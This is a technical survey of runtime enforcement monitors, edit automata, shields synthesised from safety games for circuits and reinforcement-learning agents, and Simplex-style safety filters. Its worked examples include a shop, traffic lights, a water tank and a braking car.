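A monitor that terminates every program at once is useless, though it will never allow a forbidden action. Researchers therefore require two things of an enforcement monitor:

- *Soundness*: every execution that comes out of the monitor complies with the policy.
- *Transparency*: if the program's own execution complies, the monitor leaves it unchanged, or changes it only into an equivalent one.

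A monitor can achieve soundness alone by terminating every program, or transparency alone by doing nothing. The word "equivalent" allows for harmless differences, such as the time an inserted check takes, and must be defined separately for each application. With a very loose definition, a monitor could replace a program with something quite different and still count as transparent.

Transparency has much the same purpose as maximal permissiveness in supervisory control, but is stricter. A maximally permissive supervisor may forbid a string that complies with the specification if an uncontrollable event could follow it and cause a violation, whereas a transparent monitor may not interfere with any compliant execution. Transparency does not specify how the monitor corrects an execution that breaks the policy. The monitor may drop one action, or everything that follows, as long as the result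 complies.

### Monitors that edit

Ending a program is a drastic response to a single forbidden action. In *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002), Bauer, Ligatti and Walker gave monitors other options by treating them as automata that transform a sequence of actions. A *truncation automaton* can only pass actions on or end the program. A *suppression automaton* can also drop an action and let the program continue, for instance by ignoring an attempt to send a message. An *insertion automaton* can add actions of its own, such as closing a file the program left open. An *edit automaton* can do all of these.

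An online shop shows what editing adds. Its program can take three actions: *browse* displays a product, *pay* charges the customer, and *serve* delivers what the customer has bought. The policy is that every payment must be followed immediately by service, and that nobody receives service without paying. Compliant executions consist of any number of browses and complete purchases:

(browse + pay serve)*

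Infinite executions made of the same pieces also comply. The policy is not a safety property, because an execution that violates it can comply once it continues. An execution that ends in *pay* violates the policy, since the shop has charged a customer and delivered nothing, but it complies if the next action is *serve*.

A truncation automaton has no good response when the program is about to charge the customer. If it terminates the program, it may prevent a purchase that would have complied. If it allows the charge, the program may stop before delivering anything. Truncation can at best enforce a weaker policy without interfering with compliant purchases. Under this policy, which Schneider uses as an example, the program may take no action after a payment except service. His automaton has one state in which the shop owes nothing and another in which it owes service.

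An edit automaton can suppress the payment, store it, and insert it again when the program is about to serve the customer. Suppose that the program completes one purchase and then tries to cheat on the next:

| Program's next action | Truncation automaton | Edit automaton |
|---|---|---|
| browse | allows it | allows it |
| pay | allows it; the shop now owes service | suppresses it and stores it |
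| serve | allows it; the shop owes nothing | inserts the stored payment, then allows service |
| pay | allows it; the shop owes service again | suppresses it and stores it |
| browse | terminates the program | discards the stored payment and allows browsing |
| **Resulting execution** | browse, pay, serve, pay | browse, pay, serve, browse |

The truncation automaton leaves the second customer charged but unserved, whereas the edit automaton never charges that customer. The edit automaton also reproduces the honest purchase exactly, so it is both sound and transparent for this policy.

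An edit automaton gets its extra power from being able to delay actions. If it had to let through every potentially acceptable action before seeing the next one, it would have to let the payment through, because the payment might be the start of a proper purchase. The program could then stop, and later edits could not undo the charge. Under that restriction, an edit automaton has the same problem as a truncation automaton.

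### Which policies editing adds

In *Run-Time Enforcement of Nonsafety Policies* (2009), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker identify the policies that this method can enforce. They call a policy an *infinite renewal property* if an infinite execution complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply. An edit automaton can enforce any such policy, as long as a computer can decide whether a finite execution complies and doing nothing complies.

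As in the shop, the monitor stores actions while the execution so far is not compliant and releases them all as soon as it is. If the execution is compliant at infinitely many points, every action is eventually released and the output equals the input. Otherwise, the output ends at the last compliant point. In the shop, the execution is compliant after every browse and every completed purchase.

Every safety property that meets the two provisos is a renewal property. So are some liveness properties, such as the rule that each session must end with a logout, because the monitor can hold back the whole session until the logout comes. The rule that a program may open only finitely many network connections is not a renewal property. Whenever the monitor releases some actions, the program can open another connection, and this can continue forever without the rule being broken at any particular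 moment.

The logout example also shows how unrealistic the theory can be. A program that asks for a file usually needs the contents before it can continue, so a monitor that stores the request until logout leaves the program waiting forever. The shop has the same problem if its program delivers only after the bank confirms the payment. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), object that the theory of edit automata doesn't make clear how the automaton and the program interact in general. Ligatti and Srikar Reddy had proposed *mandatory-result automata* as a remedy in 2010. These receive requests from the program, may consult the system that carries them out, and must return a result.

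### Holding actions back

Edit automata may have infinitely many states, which is convenient for proofs but not for building monitors. In *Runtime Enforcement Monitors* (2011), Falcone, Mounier and colleagues describe monitors with finitely many states and a separate memory for delayed actions. At each step the monitor can *store* the current action, *dump* the stored actions together with the current one, *halt* the program, or switch itself *off* once no later action can violate the policy. In the shop, the monitor stores each payment and dumps it when service follows.

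An algorithm can compute such a monitor from an automaton for the policy. If the current state is unacceptable but an acceptable one is still reachable, the monitor stores the program's actions in memory. In an acceptable state, it releases the stored actions. If no acceptable state is reachable, it halts the program, and the unacceptable actions never leave the memory.

Falcone and colleagues relate their monitors to the *safety–progress hierarchy*, which classifies properties by how often good finite beginnings must occur. Safety properties require every beginning to be good, *guarantee* properties require at least one good beginning, and *response* properties require infinitely many. Their monitors can enforce the response properties, which include all safety and guarantee properties. This result agrees with the renewal condition, though they reached it by classifying automata.

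The result applies where actions can be delayed. Bloem and colleagues rejected halting and buffering for their hardware shields, which must produce an output at every time step.

### Actions that a monitor can only observe

The theories described so far assume that the monitor can prevent anything the program does. The clock in Schneider's example of waiting times is an exception, and Basin and colleagues build a theory around such exceptions. They divide actions into *controllable* ones, which the monitor can prevent by terminating the system, and *only observable* ones, which it sees but cannot prevent. Clock ticks are only observable. For many monitors, administrative decisions made elsewhere in the system, such as giving a user a new role, are also only observable.

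A policy that forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure is enforceable. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the clock ticks, but when it observes a failure, it can block every login until enough ticks have passed.

The other policy requires every request to be followed by a delivery within three time units, unless the system stops first. After a request and three ticks without a delivery, the policy is still satisfied. The fourth tick violates it, and the monitor cannot prevent a tick. Both policies are safety properties in the usual sense, but only the first is enforceable.

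Basin and colleagues therefore tighten the definition of safety so that every violation has to be traceable to a controllable action. Let U be the set of executions that are possible at all, for instance those in which time never stops. Let O be the set of only observable actions, and let P̄ be the set of finite beginnings of compliant executions in U. An enforceable policy must satisfy

P̄O ∩ U ⊆ P̄

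In words, no action that the monitor can observe but not prevent may turn a compliant beginning into one that has no compliant continuation. This is Ramadge and Wonham's controllability condition, K̄Σu ∩ L ⊆ K̄, in different notation. The actions that the monitor can only observe correspond to the uncontrollable events, and U corresponds to the plant's language. U thus adds a small model of the program that the monitor otherwise treats as a black box, though that model may contain only the fact that time passes.

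Basin and colleagues prove that their stricter version of safety is necessary and sufficient for enforceability, if the empty execution complies and a computer can decide whether any finite execution is the beginning of a compliant one. Schneider's theorem gave only a necessary condition.

The two traditions differ when the condition fails. Basin and colleagues require both soundness and transparency, so they conclude that the delivery policy is not enforceable. Ramadge and Wonham's algorithm would instead compute the largest controllable part of the policy. It would remove the strings in which three ticks have passed since an unanswered request, then those with two ticks, and so on back to the request itself. The resulting supervisor would block every request. It would be sound and as permissive as soundness allows, but as useless as the factory owner's rule that kept the machine from ever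 starting.

Whether a monitor can enforce a given policy can also depend on which actions it can prevent and which it can only observe. Basin and colleagues consider a system that must respond to a failure by undoing all its earlier actions in reverse order before it continues. The monitor can enforce this rule if it can prevent failures, but if it can only observe them, a second failure may occur halfway through the undoing, and the monitor cannot prevent the violation.

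A computer can check whether a policy is enforceable if a finite automaton describes it. For a deterministic automaton, it only has to look for a reachable point where an action that the monitor can observe but not prevent would violate the policy. For nondeterministic automata or formulas of linear temporal logic, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so known algorithms can take exponential time in the worst case. Formulas with numerical deadlines are even harder to check. If the automaton has an unlimited stack, as the rule about undoing requires, no algorithm can answer the question for every policy. When a policy given as a finite automaton or a temporal formula is enforceable, the constructions used for the check also produce the monitor.

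### Time and uncontrollable events

Delaying an action is especially useful when the policy concerns time. If two messages must be at least five seconds apart and the program sends the second after three, a monitor can hold it for two more seconds. From 2012, Srinivas Pinisetty, Yliès Falcone, Thierry Jéron, Hervé Marchand and others developed monitors that enforce timed properties this way.

Uncontrollable events complicate this approach because the monitor cannot delay them. Renard, Falcone and colleagues address this problem in *Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events* (2015). For example, a program may write to a shared storage device that other users can lock and unlock, under a policy that forbids writing while the device is locked. The monitor can delay a write but not a lock signal. If the events arrive in the order lock, write, unlock, the monitor stores the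 write and releases it after the unlock, so the output is lock, unlock, write.

The monitor has now changed the order of events, which the usual definition of transparency does not allow. Renard and colleagues replace transparency with a weaker requirement, *compliance*. Controllable events must keep their order among themselves, and uncontrollable events must pass through immediately.

Before the monitor releases a stored action, it must also make sure that no sequence of uncontrollable events could then force a violation. This is the problem of lost states again, and Renard, Rollet and Falcone solve it in *Runtime Enforcement Using Büchi Games* (2017) as a game between the monitor and the source of the uncontrollable events.

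### Contacts with supervisory control

The resemblance to supervisory control does not show that the ideas came from there. Schneider's 2000 paper cites no work on supervisory control. Neither does the 2012 paper by Basin and colleagues, although it remarks that similar classifications of actions are common in control theory and software testing. To their knowledge, theirs was the first such investigation in policy enforcement. The closest related work they discuss is a definition of safety for systems with inputs and outputs, from research on reactive synthesis.

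The work on timed enforcement has a more direct connection to supervisory control through Marchand, who helped write the 2015 paper on uncontrollable events. He had already worked on supervisory control for years. *Supervisory Control for Opacity* (2010), which he wrote with Jérémy Dubreil and Philippe Darondeau, is about supervisors that prevent an observer from inferring a secret. His work in both fields doesn't establish which definitions, if any, passed from one to the other.

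### Monitors that act before a deadline

Later theory refines the division of actions into "controllable" and "only observable" by separating the power to block an action from the power to cause it. A monitor may have one power without the other. If it can cause deliveries, it can enforce the delivery policy after all, by making the delivery itself before the fourth tick. The timed version of supervisory control already included this solution in the form of forcible events.

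François Hublet, David Basin and colleagues developed this idea in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024). A *proactive* monitor can issue commands when a deadline approaches, without waiting for the program to act. "First-order" means a policy can refer to individual people and records, such as a rule that a company must delete a user's data within a fixed time of that user's request. Their case study used policies based on the European Union's data protection law. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025) extends the method to a richer policy language and aims to make it faster. Other researchers have begun to apply runtime enforcement to agents built on language models.

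## Shields: correcting a controller by solving a safety game

A digital circuit must produce an output at every tick of its clock, so an enforcer attached to it can't halt it or hold back its output. Bloem and colleagues designed their 2015 shield for this situation. It reads the circuit's inputs and outputs, and at each tick it passes on either the circuit's own output or a corrected one.

Shields were proposed because the two established ways to get a correct circuit often fail for large designs. *Model checking* searches the states of a finished design for a violation, but there may be too many states to search. *Reactive synthesis* computes the whole circuit from a specification, which makes verification unnecessary, but the specification must cover everything the circuit should do. Writing it can be as hard as designing the circuit by hand. A shield needs a specification of only the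 few properties that must never fail. The original design still determines all other behavior, including optimizations that nobody has specified.

### Reactive synthesis and safety games

Shield synthesis is a small-scale version of a problem that the logician Alonzo Church presented to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1962. The task is to construct a circuit that meets a given logical requirement relating its inputs to its outputs, for every sequence of inputs. J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber published a solution in 1969, and Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner studied the problem for linear temporal logic in 1989.

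The circuit must choose each output before it receives later inputs, so some specifications are impossible to meet even though every input sequence has an output sequence that satisfies them. For example, no circuit can make each output equal the next input, because it would have to predict the future. A specification that some circuit can meet is called *realizable*.

Synthesis treats the requirement as a game between the circuit, called the system, and the environment that supplies its inputs. A safety game has a finite set of states, some of them safe. In each round, the environment chooses an input i, the system then chooses an output o, and the transition function δ moves the game from its current state g to the state δ(g, i, o). The system wins if the game never leaves the safe states. Its winning region W is the set of states from which it can win whatever the environment does.

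An algorithm finds W by working backwards from the unsafe states. Let W₀ be the set of safe states, and repeat

W_{j+1} = {g ∈ W_j : for every i there is an o with δ(g, i, o) ∈ W_j}

Each pass removes the states where, for some input, the system has no output that keeps play inside the set. When a pass removes nothing, the remaining set is W.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the computation with a delivery drone that flies over a grid of cells in a south-west wind. A drone that can fly only north or east has no safe move from a cell directly west of a building. Flying east ends in a crash, and flying north may too, because a gust can push the drone diagonally. The algorithm marks this cell as dangerous, then repeatedly marks cells from which the wind can force the drone into a marked cell. It takes time proportional to the size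 of the game graph. In this game the drone moves first and the wind second, whereas a circuit reads its input before it produces its output. The order matters because the player who moves second can react to the other's choice.

Bloem and colleagues give a minimal example in which a violation becomes unavoidable one tick before it occurs. A circuit has one input and one output. If they differ, the automaton for the property moves to a state in which whether the property fails depends only on the next input. A shield can change outputs but not inputs, so it cannot prevent a violation from that state. It has to correct the mismatched output, even though that output does not itself violate the property.

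### Why a circuit needs a different kind of enforcer

The older enforcement monitors would not work for the traffic lights where the highway crosses the farm road. Schneider's monitor would halt a controller that was about to give both roads green, but the lights would still have to show something, and if they kept their last setting, the highway might stay green when an ambulance arrived. An edit automaton can drop or insert an output, but this removes or adds a time step, so every later output would be paired with the wrong input. The finite-state monitors of Falcone and colleagues would store a questionable output until later ones made it acceptable, leaving the lights without an instruction in the meantime. The only remaining correction is to replace an output with a different one in the same time step.

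A shield that always showed red to both roads would satisfy every rule, and nobody would ever get across. Bloem and colleagues exclude it by requiring minimum interference, which they define with two measures. The severity d_L is 0 if the controller's own behaviour complies with the specification, and larger values stand for worse violations. The deviation d_σ compares the shield's outputs with the controller's and increases whenever they differ. The shielded system must satisfy the specification, and at all times

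d_σ ≤ d_L

If the controller complies, the right-hand side is 0 and the shield must copy every output, which is the transparency requirement of runtime enforcement. Unlike transparency, the inequality also limits what the shield may do to a controller that misbehaves, so the shield may not step in as long as the controller could still avoid a violation by itself.

### Shielding the traffic lights

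In the two-letter notation of the example, the highway's light comes first, so gr means green for the highway and red for the farm road. Two of the rules concern a single moment: gg is never allowed, and an approaching emergency vehicle requires rr. A shield for these two needs no memory. Let p be 1 when an emergency vehicle is approaching, and let h and f be 1 when the controller gives the highway and the farm road green. The corrected lights are

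h′ = ¬p ∧ h

f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f

The shield keeps the highway's light green unless an emergency vehicle is coming. It keeps the farm road's light green unless an emergency vehicle is coming or the highway's light is also green. It passes every permitted output through unchanged, and it consists of three logic gates.

The remaining rule forbids switching between gr and rg without rr in between, so the shield must track which road had green last. The automaton for all three rules has states H (the highway has green), F (the farm road has green), and B (both have red).

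Suppose the automaton is in F and the controller produces gg. The shield can correct this to rg or rr. It has no access to the controller's internals, so it cannot determine which one the controller should have produced, and a wrong guess could cause it to treat later correct outputs as errors. Bloem and colleagues follow a principle of "innocent until proved guilty", so the shield continues to monitor from both F and B. If the next output is gr, which is a legal change from B but not from F, the shield stops tracking from F and lets the output pass. It registers a new error only if the output is illegal from every state it is tracking.

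One error may need several corrections, because the controller continues from its own internal state, which may no longer match what the lamps show. Bloem and colleagues therefore define a *k-stabilizing* shield. When a violation becomes unavoidable, the shield may deviate from the controller for at most k consecutive ticks, including the current one, and must then copy the controller's outputs again. The synthesis program tries k = 1 first and raises k until it finds a solution.

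This limit is based on the expectation that errors are rare. If the controller makes another error during the recovery period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its deviations small. In the basic construction, the shield stays in this mode permanently. A variant restarts the recovery period with each new error.

The traffic lights need only k = 1, which means that the shield deviates only at the tick of the error and never enters the fail-safe mode. Bloem and colleagues tested it on a textbook controller into which they had put two bugs. If the last car leaves the farm road at one particular moment, the controller switches directly from rg to gr. When an emergency vehicle approaches, it turns only the highway's light red. Both bugs could easily escape testing, the second because the farm road's light is red most of the time anyway.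 In the test run both appeared:

| Tick | Emergency vehicle | Controller | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | no | rg | rg |
| 7 | no | gr | **rr** |
| 8 | no | gr | gr |
| 11 | no | rr | rr |
| 12 | yes | rg | **rr** |
| 13 | no | rr | rr |

At tick 7 the shield inserts the missing red phase, and at tick 8 the controller's output is legal again. A shield with k = 2 could have left the farm road green at tick 7, but would then have had to correct the output at tick 8 as well.

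### The cost of a shield

The program builds the shield by solving two games. The first uses only the properties and yields their winning region. The controller counts as making an error when it leaves this region, even if it has not yet broken a rule. In the second game, the shield plays against an environment that chooses both the circuit's inputs and the controller's outputs. The shield must keep its own outputs legal and may deviate from the controller's outputs only during a recovery period. Because the environment can choose any controller output, the resulting shield works for every possible controller.

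Let |R| be the number of states in the combined automaton for the properties to be enforced. Let |V| be the same number for any properties that the controller is already known to satisfy. Bloem and colleagues prove that the computation takes time of the order of

k² · 2^{2|R|} · |V|⁴ · |R|²

The size of the controller does not appear in this bound, so shielding a large design is no harder than shielding a small one with the same rules. But the rules can make shielding much harder, because |R| is in the exponent and adding a rule can multiply |R|. The exponent arises because the shield tracks sets of possible states.

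The program took a fraction of a second for the three traffic-light rules. The optimized circuit has 41 gates and five one-bit latches. It could probably be smaller, since most of its states are unreachable or duplicates and three states are enough to describe its behaviour.

Bloem and colleagues also tried combinations of rules for a bus arbiter, the circuit that decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection. A combination with 12 states and three outputs took a tenth of a second. Another with 12 states but seven outputs was unfinished after an hour, as were two more of the nine combinations. They say the critical rules in a real system are usually few and often need only one state. The method therefore suits designers who can keep their list of critical rules short.

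Deadlines can also make shields large and slow to synthesize, because the automaton has to count steps. One test rule required that after an event q, an event p must happen before an event r. With a limit of 12 steps on the reaction time, synthesis took 5.4 seconds and produced 2,901 gates. With 16 steps, it took 377 seconds and produced 13,140 gates. Other deadlines were much easier to handle. A rule that p must happen within 256 steps took 33 seconds and needed only 134 gates.

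A small correction can also have a larger effect than the definition of minimum interference captures, as in the arbiter example. One rule forbids any new access until a burst of four transfers has finished. Bloem and colleagues gave the arbiter a bug that made it count one transfer too many, so it sent the start signal for the next burst early. The shield blocked that signal, changing one output at one tick. The arbiter then continued as if the burst had begun and sent no new start signal until the four transfers would have finished. The system lost a whole burst, but the deviation measure counts only the one changed signal.

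For some realizable specifications, no finite recovery period is long enough. For example, a specification might require a circuit, from the start, either to keep output A on and output B off for ever, or to keep A off for ever. If a faulty design starts with both on, the shield must commit to one pattern, and the design may then follow the other. The shield would then have to correct every later output because of a single error. Bloem and colleagues show how to detect such cases in advance with a *Büchi game*, in which the system must reach certain states infinitely often. A later variant, the *admissible* shield, has no fixed limit on recovery and returns control as soon as the controller's own behaviour permits.

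### A shield for a learning agent

Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea from the 2015 paper to reinforcement learning, in a 2017 preprint and a 2018 conference paper. Two of them, Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu, had already combined synthesis with learning in another 2015 paper, written with Min Wen. Their method synthesized a strategy that allowed several correct actions, and the agent learned which of these performed best. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that this method did not work with function approximation, which lets an agent generalize across more states than it could list, often by using a neural network. The shield avoids this restriction because it is separate from the agent. It is also computed only from what is relevant to safety.

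The 2015 shield had no model of its environment, so any input could follow any output. That is reasonable for an ambulance approaching a crossing but not for the hot-water tank, where the next level depends on the current level and the valve. If the level could drop from 50 litres to 0 in a second, no shield could keep the tank from running dry. The designer therefore supplies an abstraction, a simplified automaton that allows at least everything the real environment can do. It contains no probabilities and can be finite even if the real environment has infinitely many states.

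An observer function reduces each real state to a label, such as the water level in whole litres. The abstraction and the automaton for the specification both read pairs of a label and an action. The construction then runs as follows:

1. Form a game whose states are pairs (q, m), where q is a state of the specification automaton and m is a state of the abstraction. In each round the environment chooses a label l, the system chooses an action a, and both automata move.
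2. Let Q and M be the two sets of states, and F and F_M the subsets in which the specification and the abstraction still hold. The safe states of the game are (F × M) ∪ (Q × (M ∖ F_M)).
3. Compute the winning region W.
4. Turn W into a shield.

The union in step 2 means the system also wins if the environment does something the abstraction rules out. Without the union, the environment could win every game by emptying the tank at once, and the winning region would be useless.

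Step 4 has two versions. A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses and gives it the list of all safe actions. If g is the current game state and l the latest label, the list is

λ(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

A post-posed shield acts after the agent has chosen an action a:

λ(g, l, a) = a if δ(g, l, a) ∈ W, and otherwise a′

Here a′ is some fixed action that leads into W. In both versions the shield updates g with the action the environment receives. It does not have to reconstruct what the agent intended, and it needs no recovery period or fail-safe mode. This suits a learner, which routinely tries unsafe actions and would make too many errors for a shield built to handle rare ones.

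Alshiekh and colleagues define minimum interference slightly differently. The shield must restrict the agent as rarely as possible, but the replacement a′ may be any safe action, however little it resembles the agent's choice. To give the agent some influence over the replacement, they let it submit a ranked list of actions. The shield carries out the highest-ranked safe action and selects a safe action itself only if the whole list is unsafe.

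A preemptive shield lets the agent make the final decision, but the learning algorithm must accept a list of actions that changes from step to step. In their 2025 overview, Könighofer and colleagues call the two kinds of shield "pre-shielding" and "post-shielding", and note that several popular algorithms now have "masked" versions that accept such a list. A post-posed shield can be attached to almost any agent, including one that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. The conference version by Alshiekh and colleagues includes only the post-posed shield.

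### The water tank worked through

The shield needs upper and lower limits on each flow to keep the tank's level above 0 and below 100 litres. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. In one second, the level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres with the valve open and falls by 0 to 1 litre with it closed.

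In the conference version, the abstraction has 100 states, one for each whole litre from 0 to 99. The specification automaton has six states, three for each of the two valve settings. In one of the three, the valve is free to change, and in the other two it must hold its setting for one or two more seconds. To the resulting 600 pairs, Alshiekh and colleagues add one error state for all violations of the specification and one "paradise" state for all violations of the abstraction, for a total of 602 game states.

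Most of these are winning. The losing ones arise when the valve is locked in the wrong position. At 1 litre, a closed valve that must hold for one more second is lost, because the level may fall to 0. At 2 litres, a closed valve that must hold for two more seconds is lost for the same reason. Near the top, each second that an open valve must still hold can add 2 litres. In whole litres, the winning region is:

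| Valve | Winning levels |
|---|---|
| closed, free to change | 1 to 99 |
| closed, one more second to hold | 2 to 99 |
| closed, two more seconds to hold | 3 to 99 |
| open, free to change | 1 to 99 |
| open, one more second to hold | 1 to 97 |
| open, two more seconds to hold | 1 to 95 |

The shield permits an action only if every possible result lies in this table. This gives the 93-litre limit for opening the valve, since 93 + 6 = 99. The shield also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, because closing it stops the inflow for three seconds, in which the tank can lose 3 litres. From 4 litres the level can fall only to 1, but from 3 it can reach 0.

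Alshiekh and colleagues report these two limits, and the same arithmetic gives two more. A closed valve that is free to change must open at 1 litre, and an open one must close at 98 or 99. Between 4 and 93 litres, the agent may choose either valve position whenever the valve is free to change, so it can learn which levels save energy.

The state with 3 litres in the tank and the valve open and free is winning, because the valve can stay open. Only closing it is forbidden. Staying open is safe because the inflow is always at least 1 litre a second and the outflow is at most that. If the inflow could fall to half a litre a second, heavy use could drain the tank whatever the valve did. The winning region would then be empty, and no shield would exist.

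### Correctness and minimum interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct, meaning that the specification always holds and the agent always has at least one action available. Play starts inside the winning region. By definition, from every state in that region and for every label the environment may produce, at least one action leads to another winning state. The shield permits only such actions, so the agent always has one available and play never leaves the region. Every state in the region is safe in the game, so the specification can fail only after the environment behaves in a way the abstraction does not allow.

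The proof of minimum interference has to show that every blocked action needed to be blocked. If the shield blocks an action after some history, that action would have taken play out of the winning region, so the environment could have forced a violation while keeping to the abstraction. Because the specification is a safety property, the violation would come after finitely many steps.

The real environment might never behave that way. Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second environment that agrees with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, but gives every finite sequence of events the abstraction allows a positive probability. In this environment, permitting the action would create a risk of violation that nothing the agent did later could remove. A shield cannot distinguish the two environments, so any shield that guarantees safety in every environment the abstraction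 covers must block the action.

Both proofs depend on the abstraction. In the tank example, the shield forbids closing the valve at 3 litres even if nobody is drawing hot water, because the abstraction allows for someone starting to draw it. A more precise abstraction would let the shield permit more actions, and a wrong one would void the guarantee. When no action is entirely safe, designers can use probabilistic shields, which block an action only if its risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

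### How the field's founders describe it now

The 2025 overview by Könighofer and colleagues in *Communications of the ACM* is the founders' own account of the field, since Bloem and Bettina Könighofer helped write both the 2015 paper and the one on reinforcement learning. The overview describes shielding as a form of runtime enforcement, traces shields to the 2015 work on reactive systems, and dates the first works on shielded reinforcement learning to 2018. It also notes that others arrived at similar ideas independently, in particular Nathan Fulton and André Platzer, whose method uses a theorem prover to check a learning agent's actions in continuous settings. Unlike the two founding papers, it cites Ramadge and Wonham, and it describes supervisory control theory as a general framework in which shielding can be interpreted.

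Researchers first applied shields to computer games and only recently to robotics and autonomous driving. According to the overview, the best current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. State explosion limits these methods, as it does in supervisory control.

One response is to compute the shield while the system runs. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service robot that has no decision to make until it reaches the end of a corridor. While the robot travels, a computer can assess the actions that will be available there, taking into account where other robots may have moved by then. It never has to analyse situations that do not arise. However, the computation has no guaranteed finishing time, so the robot must be able to wait. The computation also covers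 only a limited number of steps ahead, so the shield may let the robot enter a position where every action is risky.

Liveness properties remain harder to enforce than safety properties. A shield can keep a drone from using up its battery before it reaches its destination, which keeps arrival possible, much as a nonblocking supervisor does. This is enough if the agent explores at random and will eventually try the right actions. Otherwise the shield has to force the drone towards its destination at some point, and it is unclear when, since the drone might have gone there by itself a little later. The 2025 overview mentions an approach that assigns a penalty to each violation and each intervention, so that the shield can weigh one against the other.

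## Backup controllers and safety filters from control engineering

The shield for the water tank treats the level as one of a hundred whole numbers. A car's speed and its distance from a wall vary continuously, so an algorithm cannot check their values one by one. Control engineers start from a simple controller they already trust. They work out the states from which it can still keep the system safe, let a complex controller run within those states, and switch to the simple one before the system leaves them.

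*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with a list-sorting example. Suppose programmers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They can still use the fast program if a small verified component lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them. A timer limits the fast program's running time, and a quick check determines whether its output is in order. If it misses the deadline or fails the check, the slow program sorts the list.

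A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list because often nobody can tell whether the command is correct. An unexpected rudder movement may be a fault or a good response to a gust. Sha's method therefore checks whether the simple controller could still take over after the command. If it could, the system carries out the complex controller's command without knowing whether it is correct.

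### The Simplex architecture

In Sha's Simplex architecture, the complex controller and the verified controller run side by side. A state is *recoverable* if the verified controller can take over there and keep the system safe from then on. In each control cycle:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The verified controller computes a command of its own.
3. A monitor predicts the state that the complex controller's command would produce.
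4. If that state is recoverable, the switch passes the complex controller's command to the plant. Otherwise it passes the verified controller's.

A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in recoverable states. The monitor accepts a command only after checking that it leads to a recoverable state, and the verified controller's command leads to one by definition.

Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller was new and sophisticated. Its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle. The older control laws count as "simple" because engineers understand them well.

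The computer that runs the architecture must also prevent faults in the complex software from corrupting the simple controller, and must always give the simple controller the computing time it needs. Schneider required a similar isolation between a monitor and its target.

The designer has to decide when the complex controller gets control back after a switch. Hobbs and colleagues call a system *unlatched* if it returns control as soon as the danger condition ends, and *latched* if it waits for a separate release condition. An unlatched system may switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call *chatter*. Chatter can wear out machinery and make the ride unpleasant.

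### Computing the switching point

The car heading for the cliff needed 45 metres to stop. This is the stopping distance at a speed v of 30 metres per second if the brakes reduce the speed by b = 10 metres per second every second:

v² / 2b = 900 / 20 = 45 metres

A real switch takes time. Suppose 0.2 seconds pass between the measurement and the moment the brakes take hold. With τ for this delay, the switching distance is

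D = vτ + v² / 2b = 6 + 45 = 51 metres

If the monitor triggers braking 50 metres from the edge, the car has only 44 metres left when the brakes take hold, and it goes over. The complex controller may also be accelerating the car during the delay. At 3 metres per second squared, the car covers 6.06 metres and reaches 30.6 metres per second, so the switching distance rises to about 52.9 metres. Engineers usually add a further buffer for measurement and model errors.

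The switching distance also depends strongly on speed. Without the extra acceleration, it is only 14.25 metres at 15 metres per second. The monitor therefore needs a boundary defined by both distance and speed rather than a fixed line on the road.

### The largest safe set

Which states are recoverable depends on the backup controller. A car that can only brake may crash from a state where a car that can also swerve would not. To describe what any controller could achieve, let F be the set of failure states, and let f(x, u, d) be the next state when the system is in state x, the controller applies u and the disturbance from the surroundings is d. A set Ω is *controlled invariant* if some policy keeps the system in Ω once it starts there, whatever the disturbances. If Ω also contains no states in F, it is a safe set.

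The *maximal safe set* Ω*, which mathematicians call the *viability kernel*, contains every state from which some policy can avoid F forever. It corresponds to the winning region of a safety game in which the disturbance is the opponent. The same backward iteration computes it, except that the controller moves first, as in the delivery drone example, and needs a u that works for every d. If the car can only brake, and its brakes act at once, Ω* contains the states in which its distance from the edge is at least v²/(2b).

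For continuous states, the iteration needs a different form. Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit and evasion at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, found a way to replace the yes-or-no question with a number. Whether a pursuer catches an evader becomes a question of how close the pursuer can get. For safety, let g(x) measure how far x is from failure, with negative values inside F. The value of a state is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller plays as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as possible. Over a limited number of steps, the calculation runs backwards from the last one:

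V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_d V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) }

As the number of steps grows, this approaches a function V, and Ω* is the set where V is at least 0. For the car, V is the distance left after braking as hard as possible. V is 5 metres when the starting distance is 50 metres and −5 metres when it is 40 metres.

A filter built from V lets every command through unless the worst possible next state has a negative value, in which case it applies the best safety policy instead. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) calls this filter "least-restrictive" because it overrides a command only if the command could take the system out of Ω*. In practice, the computer evaluates V on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. Six variables at 100 values each need a trillion points, and Hsu and colleagues put the method's limit at about six variables.

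### Simulating the backup manoeuvre

Designers can avoid computing a large safe set in advance by simulating the backup manoeuvre while the system runs. They need only a small set of states known to be safe, which Hobbs and colleagues call a *backup set*. Examples of such states are a car at rest, a fixed-wing aircraft circling in clear air, and a spacecraft in a safe orbit. At each cycle the monitor simulates the proposed command followed by the backup manoeuvre. It accepts the command if the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in the backup set.

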